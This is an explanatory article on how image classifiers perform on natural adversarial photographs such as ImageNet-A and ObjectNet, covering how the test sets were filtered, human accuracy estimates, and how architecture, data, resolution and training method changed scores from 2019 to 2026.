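# Image classifiers on natural adversarial examples and their reliance on colour and texture

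## What an image classifier outputs and what counts as a natural adversarial example

An image classifier is a program that picks one label for a photograph from a fixed list, such as "lynx" or "school bus". A natural adversarial example is a real, unedited photograph that people classify easily but trained classifiers get wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs covering 200 kinds of animals, foods and everyday objects. Researchers use such images to find out what classifiers rely on, because a classifier can score well on ordinary photographs by using a rule that happens to work on them but may fail on others.

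### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A typical classifier takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next. The last layer outputs a score, or "logit", for each class. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and slightly adjusts the weights so that the score of the right class rises relative to the others.

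Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities. If there are K classes with scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a made-up classifier with three classes:

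| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 72% | 88% |
| Lynx | 2.0 | 7.39 | 27% | 12% |
| Candle | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1% | under 0.1% |

The classifier's answer is "Persian cat", the class with the highest score. Its confidence is the probability it gives to that answer, here 72%. This is the usual definition, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also uses it. Accuracy, which papers call top-1 accuracy, is the share of test photographs whose highest-scoring class is the right one.

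The last column of the table shows how confidence can change without accuracy changing. Doubling every score preserves the ranking, so the classifier gives the same answer, but its confidence rises from 72% to 88%. If the photograph shows a lynx, the answer is wrong in both cases. How well confidence matches accuracy is called calibration. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so if the photograph showed a bicycle, this classifier would still divide 100% among a cat, a lynx and a candle.

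### ImageNet and the networks trained on it

Most of these classifiers are trained and tested on ImageNet. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had each one labelled by hand with one of 1,000 categories. The dataset has 1.28 million photographs for training and another 50,000, the validation set, for checking the result. The parent collection of about 14 million images is also called ImageNet, but in this literature the name nearly always means the 1,000-class version.

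For years the standard classifier was the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a bit of fur, wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft, introduced ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Its distinctive feature is that every small block of layers adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet-50 reached about 77% accuracy on ImageNet. That figure looks low partly because the 1,000 classes include some that are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

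A vision transformer uses no convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the network cuts an image into square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then updates each patch's list with a weighted mix of information from all the patches, using weights that the network computes from the patches' contents. Opposite corners of a photograph can therefore influence each other in the first layer. In a convolutional network, information moves only between nearby regions in each layer, so it needs many layers to travel that far.

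Vision-language models, by contrast, learn from images paired with text, mostly from the web, with no fixed list of classes. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for every class ("A photo of a lynx.") and CLIP computes how similar the photograph's list is to each sentence's. Those similarities, multiplied by a scaling factor, are the scores that go into softmax. CLIP got 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training photographs. SigLIP 2 is a newer family of the same kind from Google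 DeepMind. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, trained it on a collection of 10 billion images to judge, separately for each pairing of an image with a text, whether the two belong together.

All these percentages should be read with caution, because ImageNet allows only one label per photograph and many photographs fit several. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 of the validation photographs, covering 625 classes. About 38% showed objects from several ImageNet classes, and about 4% showed none. On those photographs EVA-02, a leading vision transformer, scored 90% against the original labels. Some of the errors counted on ordinary ImageNet are therefore faults in the labels. ImageNet-A's creators tried to avoid this problem by choosing photographs that fit only one class.

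### Cues, shortcuts and distribution shift

A cue is any property of an image that carries information about the label. Shape is the outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is a fine, repeated surface pattern, such as fur, scales or wood grain. Colour and background are also cues. For example, a patch of strong yellow is some evidence for a banana or a lemon, whatever its outline.

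In most photographs, shape and texture indicate the same class, so it is hard to tell which one a classifier uses. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with a picture that had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". The other 997 classes, including every kind of cat, received about 0.1% in total.

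A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails on other images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) repeats the common example of a cow on grass. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, "grass" is an excellent predictor of "cow" in those photographs, but it fails when a cow is on a beach.

A shortcut is a different failure from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training photographs but fails on new photographs of the same kind, so an ordinary test reveals it. A shortcut still works on those new photographs, because the cows in them stand on grass too. Revealing it takes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the kind of images a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. Researchers commonly use ImageNet-A as one such shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation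 for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses the ordinary ImageNet validation set as its reference point and describes ImageNet-A as a shift towards unusual appearances, viewpoints and backgrounds.

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained classifiers and outputs the class with the highest average. Averaging helps when the classifiers make mistakes on different photographs, because the others can then outweigh an error by one of them. Kaiming He and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an ensemble of six networks. The correct class was missing from the ensemble's five highest-scoring classes for 3.57% of the test photographs. The same error rate for their best single network was 4.49%, measured on the validation photographs.

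### What makes an example natural and adversarial

The word "adversarial" comes from research on attacks, where an adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the textbook case: a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. The attacker has computed a tiny change to the pixels that moves the scores in the wrong direction. A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph, called adversarial because its collectors deliberately looked for photographs that a classifier fails on.

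Artificially corrupted images are also distinct from natural adversarial examples. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes the ImageNet-C test set as ordinary ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather and similar corruptions. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. In such tests, researchers have the clean original and know exactly what changed. A natural adversarial example has no clean original, so finding out why a classifier got it wrong takes further experiments.

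The term also excludes photographs that are too dark, cluttered or blurred for people to make out. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the final ImageNet-A images by hand for clarity, and they estimate human accuracy on them at about 90%. That estimate is for their own graduate students, some of whom had memorised the class list to do the picking, so it describes people who know the options well. Even they missed about one in ten, so a small part of the collection is hard for humans too, but that does not describe the collection as a whole. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), which tests 22 vision-language models on several kinds of difficult image, at one point calls natural adversarial examples "inherently ambiguous or misclassified". However, the hand-picking was meant to remove ambiguous images, and the same paper repeats the 90% figure.

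Older papers sometimes use the term differently. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) defines a "natural adversarial image" as a misclassified photograph that the classifier would get right after an imperceptible change. This definition requires the photograph to lie close to the classifier's border between two answers, but does not require it to be easy for people to classify.

Whether a photograph counts as a natural adversarial example also depends on the classifier. A later model may correctly classify an image that ResNet-50 misclassified in 2019, but the image remains part of ImageNet-A.

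### The puzzle

Standard classifiers usually reach 90% accuracy or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. People can still name the objects in ImageNet-A's own photographs of those classes, but a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch got only 2.17% right, or about 163 of the 7,500. Random guessing among 200 classes would get 0.5%. A low score was expected for ResNet-50 because the collectors had used networks of that design to pick the photographs, but DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network that they had not used, got 2.16%.

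The drop in accuracy has several possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The classifiers may have overfitted to ImageNet. The drop may result from how the images were selected, because a classifier will do badly on a test made up only of images it got wrong. The classifiers may rely on shortcuts, particularly backgrounds. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed, for instance, that networks associate wood with nails and snow with shovels. The classifiers may also give too much weight to the object's texture and too little to its shape, or too much to its colour.

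## How the test images are chosen by making a classifier fail

The strength of each of these explanations depends partly on which photographs are in ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded a huge number of photographs, discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and selected from the rest by hand. They call this adversarial filtration.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The team first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that confusing any two would be an "egregious" error, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a forgivable one, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", products that had changed a lot since 2012 such as "iPod", abstract classes such as "spiral", and classes that mostly appear as backdrops, such as "valley". They also removed some overlapping classes, keeping "bee",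 for example, but not "honeycomb", "bee house" or "bee eater".

The photographs came from iNaturalist (a website where users post and identify wildlife), the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The team preferred labels and tags supplied by users because image search engines may rank their results with convolutional networks, and such a ranking would hide the photographs that these networks fail on. The photographs from DuckDuckGo may still be affected by this problem.

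Two ResNet-50s, both trained on the full ImageNet training set, then classified every photograph. One had extra training on only the 200 classes, and for the other the team ignored the scores for the remaining 800. Both networks could therefore predict only one of the 200 classes, which rules out some near misses. For example, neither could mislabel a dragonfly as a damselfly, because ImageNet's "damselfly" class is not among the 200.

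Each of the two networks classified ten crops of the photograph, normally the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each. The team discarded the photograph if any of the twenty predictions was correct, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, turned up far too often, so the team allowed each one at most 15 times in the shortlist. Finally, people went through the shortlist and kept valid, good-quality photographs that showed only one of the classes.

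For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. A "basic filter", presumably the test by the two networks, left 8,925. The shortlist had 1,452, with at most 15 for each wrong label, so the networks had mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 different things. From these, people picked 80, or about one in a thousand of the original download. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they could have picked hundreds more, so the class is not small for lack of failures.

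### Low confidence in the right class

The 15% rule limits the confidence in the right class but sets no minimum for the confidence in the wrong one. Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a dragonfly and gives "dragonfly" 9%, "banana" 11%, and spreads the other 80% thinly over the remaining classes. The photograph stays in the set, even though the network is very unsure of its wrong answer. If the network instead gives "dragonfly" 16% and "banana" 84%, its mistake is confident, but the photograph is removed because 16% is over the limit.

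*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* gets this the wrong way round. It describes the team as deleting photographs that ResNet-50 "misclassified with low confidence", which would have left only confident mistakes. ImageNet-A does contain some very confident ones. A ResNet-50 labelled one photograph of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although there was no pumpkin or carved face in it. Other photographs produce much weaker errors. ResNeXt-50, a related network, called a garter snake a stone wall with only 32% confidence. The high confidence is therefore something researchers observed in the finished set, and the filter did not build it in. (For the companion set ImageNet-O, the team did select for high confidence.)

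### Distance from ordinary ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance to measure how much their photographs differed from ordinary ones. The distance was about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's own training and test photographs.

The calculation starts by running every photograph through a trained network and keeping the list of numbers from one of its last layers. For each set of photographs, it then takes the average list, m, and the covariance matrix, C, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance between two sets is

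|m_1 − m_2|² + trace(C_1 + C_2 − 2(C_1 C_2)^(1/2))

where "trace" means the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If the network gave just one number per photograph, this would shrink to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Two sets with averages of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 would be 9 + 1 = 10 apart.

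The gap between 50 and 1 is large, but it mostly shows that a network responds differently to ImageNet-A. The standard version of the measure takes its numbers from Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the team chose these photographs because a similar network misclassified them, so a large distance is unsurprising. The size of the set could also have raised the distance, since the measure tends to come out higher for smaller sets. If the comparison used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of the distance would also reflect the different mix of subjects.

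### How good are people at this?

The human score matters more, because a photograph that people also get wrong is simply hard. The paper gives the 90% estimate from the team's own students in one sentence and does not describe a test. The students' familiarity with the classes raises the score. Hand-picking also raises it, because the people choosing the photographs removed ones that looked unclear to them.

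*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* reports lower figures from an independent test. Four annotators who were new to the photographs practised on ordinary ImageNet until they scored at least 90%, then classified ImageNet-A's objects with most of the background cropped away. Two of them scored 79.5% and 76.7%. The comparison is imperfect because cropping removes both distracting clutter and context that can help people.

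Human scores also vary a lot between individuals. Russakovsky and colleagues gave two trained annotators five guesses per photograph on ordinary ImageNet. One missed 5.1% of the photographs and the other missed 12.0%.

Uncertainty about human accuracy doesn't undermine the original finding, since even 77% is far above ResNet-50's 2%, but it does matter for judging recent models. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a paper on Meta's image and video networks, compares several recent networks by freezing each one and training only a final layer on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, Meta's Perception Encoder scored 89.0%, its Xray network 88.9% and Google's SigLIP 2 84.6%. These networks are close to human accuracy if people score 90%, but well above it if the true figure for a newcomer is nearer 78%, and the human estimate is too rough to tell which.

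Models trained on web images may also have been trained on some of the test images, because ImageNet-A's photographs were on public websites before anyone collected them.

### ObjectNet: hard photographs without a filter

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from new photographs instead of web images, and did not use a classifier to filter them. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. For example, a worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, from above.

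The team did not use a classifier to select the photographs. They started with 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and rejected about 48%, often because workers had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. This left 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, of which 113 are also ImageNet classes.

On those 113 classes, six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. People scored about 95%, a preliminary figure from seven annotators. In some ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, since the objects are mostly central and rarely hidden behind anything.

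Barbu and colleagues controlled the conditions, so they could see which ones lowered accuracy. For a ResNet-152, accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. When they counted only the favourable conditions, the classifier regained most of the lost accuracy. Retraining the last layer on ObjectNet photographs helped less than such retraining usually does. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per class, and only to 50% with 64.

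It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the objects themselves. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, points out that the networks had to classify the whole scene, which may contain several objects, and that ObjectNet has biases of its own. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), showing the networks only the object improves performance by 20–30%. ObjectNet therefore partly tests whether a network can find the right object in a room.

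### Filtering against stronger models

ResNet-50 is now a weak filter, and later collections have used stronger ones. For *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a large version of CLIP. They resized each image to 36 scales, cropped it at nine positions per scale, and kept it only if CLIP misclassified all 324 versions. The candidates came from existing test sets, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet itself, along with sketches, artworks and artificially corrupted images. ImageNet-Hard therefore consists only partly of natural adversarial examples.

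When a better model is used as the filter, a larger share of its apparent mistakes are really labelling errors. After a first clean-up left 13,630 images, Taesiri and colleagues flagged 3,133 as doubtful, and human reviewers rejected 2,280 of those. The final set has 10,980 images, and its creators estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still noisy. If all of those labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 85%.

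*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the idea to vision-language models that answer questions. It uses pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP or BLIP-2, another vision-language model, mixed up, for example by matching the first photograph more closely to the second one's caption. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and a question stayed only if two human annotators agreed on the answers. LongCLIP, a variant of CLIP, filtered a second batch of photographs.

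Each test item has two photographs and two questions, and a model gets the point only if all four answers are right. Guessing scores 6.3%. Part of the difficulty has little to do with vision, because many models tend to give the same answer, such as "yes", whatever the photograph shows. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o's decision threshold so that it had to give each answer twice per item, its score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%.

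Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) have since applied this approach to medical images in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. Jia and colleagues used an algorithm to search for prompts that make an image generator produce animals a classifier gets wrong. One such prompt was "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". CLIP models got 38.25% of such pictures right. These pictures are not natural adversarial examples because they are generated rather than photographed, but they are selected in the same way.

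The table below compares the four main collections. Its last column gives a high score from the tests described above, with the year of the test or model.

| Test set | What made the selection | People | Score of the filtering model | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Two ResNet-50s, then people | About 90%, roughly estimated | About 0% | 89.0% (Perception Encoder, 2026) |
| ObjectNet | Random room, angle and rotation | About 95%, preliminary | No filter | 83.8% (Xray, 2026) |
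| ImageNet-Hard | CLIP with 324 crops, then people | – | 1.9% | 39.0% (EfficientNet-L2, 2023) |
| NaturalBench | CLIP and BLIP-2, then people | 92.1% | 2.1% to 7.7% (BLIP-2) | 55.1% (OpenAI o3, 2025) |

The lower two high scores come from older models, so they probably understate what the newest ones can do.

The model used to filter the images always scores near the bottom on the resulting test, and this can reverse a ranking. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 7.3% on ImageNet-Hard and easily beats the CLIP model used to filter that dataset. On ImageNet-A, the same CLIP model scores 71.3% and AlexNet scores 1.8%.

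## How accuracy varies with architecture, training data and training method

AlexNet scores 1.8% on ImageNet-A, while recent networks score around 90%. Between AlexNet and these models, networks grew, attention largely replaced convolutions, and the training data went from about a million labelled photographs to billions of images from the web. Many published comparisons change all of this at once, so they show that newer models are better but not why. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful, and most of the early ones come from ImageNet-A's creators.

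### Architecture, with the same training photographs

Between 2019 and 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested more than twenty networks trained only on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose slightly with depth, from 1.2% for an 18-layer ResNet to 2.2% with 50 layers and 6.1% with 152. ResNeXt-101 splits the filters in its layers into 32 groups, and doubling the width of each group also raised accuracy, from 5.9% to 10.2%.

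Some changes to the building blocks raised accuracy more. Squeeze-and-Excitation averages each filter's response over the whole image, then uses those averages to strengthen some filters and weaken others. Adding it to ResNet-50 raised accuracy to 6.2%, about the same gain as tripling the number of layers. Res2Net splits the filters inside each block into groups and feeds each group's output into the next, so a single block can respond to patterns of several sizes. With these blocks, the 50-layer network scored 14.6% and the 152-layer one 22.4%.

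Other networks could score higher than ResNet-50 partly because ResNet-50 was the network used to filter the images. That can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are also different networks and both scored about 2%.

The highest score in these tests was 28.2%, from a vision transformer called DeiT-base. Its smaller versions, DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, got 19.1% and 7.3%. DeiT-small beat Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of weights, by 4.5 points. We can't tell from this comparison whether DeiT's use of attention helped, because its training also used heavy augmentation, including a technique called Mixup, and Mixup alone gave a ResNet-50 an extra 4.4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem in their paper.

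### Altering the training photographs

Augmentation randomly changes the training photographs so that the network learns from more varied ones. The team compared several kinds of augmentation on ResNet-50, which had 2.2% accuracy without any.

Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each photograph, gave 4.4%. AugMix distorts a photograph in several ways and blends the distorted copies together, and it gave 3.8%. Mixup blends two different photographs, like a double exposure, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

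new image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B

new label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the two photographs are a lynx (image A) and a candle (image B), the target label is 70% lynx and 30% candle. Mixup reached 6.6% accuracy. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another and divides the label according to area, did best at 7.3%. Moment Exchange, which mixes photographs inside the network by giving one's intermediate values the average and spread of another's, reached 5.5%.

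The three best techniques all combine two photographs, while the weaker ones alter a single photograph. Even with CutMix, the network classified only about 550 of the 7,500 images correctly, up from 163.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy slightly, to 1.7%. This method applies a pixel attack to each training photograph and trains the network to classify the altered version correctly. The drop is only about 37 fewer photographs classified correctly, and the model came from a different team, so this result means little on its own. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which aims to reduce reliance on texture, barely changed accuracy.

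These techniques did better on other tests. AugMix and stylised training, for example, help with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The ImageNet-A results suggest that these improvements don't necessarily carry over to difficult real photographs.

### More labelled photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, the parent collection with roughly 21,000 classes, and then trained it further on the usual 1,000 classes. It scored 11.4%, so roughly ten times more data added about nine points. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from the larger number of photographs or the wider range of classes.

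The kind of training data also affects accuracy. Earlier research found that networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, develop more filters that respond to objects and fewer that respond to textures, so the team thought such a network might make different mistakes. They trained a ResNet-50 on Places365 and then on ImageNet, and it scored 1.6%, lower than the network trained on ImageNet alone.

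"Natural Adversarial Examples" concluded that better architectures were a more promising route than more data, since Res2Net blocks had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 12 percentage points without any extra training images. But the conclusion rested on a tenfold increase in data, which is small by later standards. Meta's Perception Encoder, a vision-language model from 2025, was trained on 5.4 billion images, about 4,000 times as many as ImageNet has.

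### Why test conditions matter

Many recent networks aren't built to output ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers have to add a way of classifying. They can match photographs to class names without further training, as is done with CLIP (a zero-shot test), or train only a final layer on ImageNet (a linear probe).

Whether a model is tested zero-shot or with a linear probe can change its score by several points. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model zero-shot. *DINOv3* (2025), also from Meta, used linear probes and reports the lower figures already quoted, 89.0% for the same model and 84.6% for the largest SigLIP 2, which scores 90.5% zero-shot. On ordinary ImageNet, both models score higher with a probe. Perception Encoder gets 85.4% zero-shot and 89.3% with a probe, and SigLIP 2 gets 85.0% and 89.1%.

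The gap may arise because the final layer learns cues that work on ImageNet's photographs but not on ImageNet-A's. The two teams also prepared the images differently, which may explain part of the gap.

A probe can also badly understate a network's ability. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that a probe of MAE, a large transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, scored only 10.2%. DINO, a smaller transformer trained on the same photographs with a different method, scored 23.9%. MAE networks do much better when the training on labels adjusts all their weights instead of just a final layer, so the 10.2% is partly due to the probe.

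Accuracy also depends on how many classes a model can choose from. A model limited to ImageNet-A's 200 classes cannot mistake an object for a similar one among ImageNet's other 800. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports allowing only the 200.

Other details of the testing have smaller effects. Huang and colleagues describe each class with 80 sentences and average the results, while other teams use one sentence. Bolya and colleagues prepare the images in two ways, cropping the centre or squashing the whole image into a square, and report whichever gives the higher score. The mid-sized Perception Encoder gets 89.0% in its creators' test, with images 336 pixels wide, and 90.2% in Huang and colleagues' test, at 384 pixels. A difference of a point or two between papers therefore isn't enough to rank two models.

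### Scores from 2019 to 2026

| Model | Tested | Training data | Type of test | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2019–21 | ImageNet | Trained classifier | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 2019–21 | ImageNet | Trained classifier | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 2019–21 | ImageNet | Trained classifier | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 2019–21 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | Trained classifier | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | 2019–21 | ImageNet | Trained classifier | 22.4% |
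| DeiT-base | 2021 | ImageNet | Trained classifier | 28.2% |
| OpenCLIP, very large | 2023 | 2 billion image-text pairs | Linear probe, 224 pixels | 63.8% |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | Images without text or labels | Linear probe, 512 pixels | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 2025 | 10 billion images with text | Zero-shot, 384 pixels | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 2025 | 5.4 billion images with text, 22 million videos | Zero-shot, 448 pixels | 92.6% |
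| SigLIP 2, mid-sized | 2026 | 10 billion images with text | Zero-shot, 384 pixels, 200 classes | 85.6% |
| IronViT | 2026 | Under 100 million images, plus larger models as teachers | Zero-shot, 384 pixels, 200 classes | 82.0% |

Perception Encoder's 92.6% is the highest score here, slightly above the rough estimate of 90% for people. Perception Encoder also came first in the most recent comparison, by Huang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng in September 2026, ahead of the team's own model. That comparison covers only mid-sized networks, with 300 to 420 million weights in the part that processes images.

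A network can do well without training on text. DINOv3 learned from images alone, and labels were used only to train its final layer. It scored 2.3 points higher than the largest SigLIP 2 model when both were tested with the same kind of probe.

### Which changes raised the recent scores

The improvement from DeiT-base to the 2025 models reflects changes in size, data and method, so the table can't show how much each contributed. Bolya and colleagues ran a much better controlled experiment while developing Perception Encoder. They started with a standard CLIP-style transformer with about 300 million weights and a fixed set of 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They then changed the training and parts of the design step by step, keeping each earlier change and staying within the original computing budget.

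| Change | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 224 pixels | 78.9% | 68.3% |
| Begin with small images and enlarge them during training | 78.9% | 69.9% |
| Compare more image-text pairs at once, and train on twice as many in total | 79.5% | 71.8% |
| A different training algorithm with larger steps | 79.9% | 73.5% |
| Finish training at 336 pixels | 80.4% | 79.2% |
| A better way of encoding where each patch is | 80.7% | 80.9% |
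| Combine the patches with attention at the end | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Random crops, flips and brightness changes | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Extra training with hidden patches | 81.3% | 82.8% |

Together these changes removed almost half of the errors on ImageNet-A, but only about a ninth of those on ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy on difficult photographs can therefore rise a lot without new training images, and ImageNet accuracy alone would not show most of that improvement.

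The largest single gain, 5.7 points, came from higher resolution. This makes sense if the objects in ImageNet-A are often small. An object that takes up a tenth of the picture's width is about 22 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 34 pixels wide in a 336-pixel one. For EVA, a vision-language model with 17.5 billion weights, going from 224 to 336 pixels added only 1.6 points.

Because the changes in this experiment build on each other, adding them in a different order might have divided the gains between them differently. The team also judged each change partly by its effect on ImageNet-A and left out changes that didn't work. They therefore tuned the method to some extent on the test itself, which may have inflated the final scores.

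Increasing model size also helps. The SigLIP 2 versions with 300 million and 1.1 billion weights scored 84.3% and 90.5%, after training on the same number of images and with the same 384-pixel input size. The version with 100 million weights scored only 55.0%, but it takes 224-pixel images, so its lower score reflects resolution as well as size.

Larger models aren't always more accurate, though. EVA scored 87.3% at 224 pixels, below the 89.0% of a Perception Encoder with less than a fiftieth as many weights. *DINOv3* compares its network with Web-DINO, which also has 7 billion weights and learned without labels. Web-DINO scored 71.6% and DINOv3 86.9%, although they were only 2.5 points apart on ordinary ImageNet. The difference must come from the data or the training.

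SigLIP 2 is evidence that the training method matters. It added several training objectives to those of the original SigLIP, and at the same size, resolution and number of images it scored 84.3%, compared with 76.5% for the original. The selection of training images may also have changed, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

Smaller models can also learn to reproduce a larger model's outputs, such as its scores for how well each image matches each text. This technique, called distillation, raised the mid-sized Perception Encoder's accuracy from 85.6% to 88.9%. The scores of Perception Encoder's smaller versions therefore depend partly on a model several times their size, so comparing them with other small models isn't entirely fair.

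Further training on 22 million captioned videos gave a smaller boost, raising the largest Perception Encoder's accuracy from 91.2% to 92.6%. Bolya and colleagues credit the detailed, AI-written captions, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the extra training.

The best recent test of architecture comes from Huang and colleagues. Standard attention compares every patch of an image with every other patch, which takes a lot of computation for large images. In 18 of their network's 27 blocks, they replaced it with an approximation that needs less computation. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by 2.1 points on ImageNet-A. The modified network had learned by copying the original, so it was unlikely to do better, but the loss was again larger on the difficult photographs.

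The effect of the number of training images is harder to determine because none of these comparisons changes that number alone. Perception Encoder beat SigLIP 2 with about half as many images, so training on more images doesn't guarantee a higher score.

### CLIP models hardened against pixel attacks

The April 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues tested 22 models, including six CLIP models that other researchers had hardened against pixel attacks. These six averaged 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP models, although the two groups performed similarly on the standard ImageNet test. By comparison, the large CLIP model used to build ImageNet-Hard scored 71.3% in a separate test.

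SigLIP 2 did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain this, but SigLIP 2 also differs from CLIP in its training method and model sizes, and the audit didn't vary these factors separately. The team left BLIP-2 out of the classification test because it isn't designed to match images to class names. In a test of outlining the objects in the photographs, BLIP-2 did poorly on ImageNet-A. Models built on SigLIP also did comparatively well on questions that GPT-4o wrote about ImageNet-A's photographs.

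The hardened models' result is surprising at first, since hardening is supposed to make a model more reliable. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, explain how the usual method works. For a training photograph x with label y, an algorithm first searches for the most damaging small change, δ:

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

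The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The limit ε is often 1/255 of the full brightness range. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph, and repeats both steps many times.

Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore tiny changes to the pixels. It does not prepare the model for the difficulties in ImageNet-A photographs, such as unusual poses or cluttered scenes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the earlier tests showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

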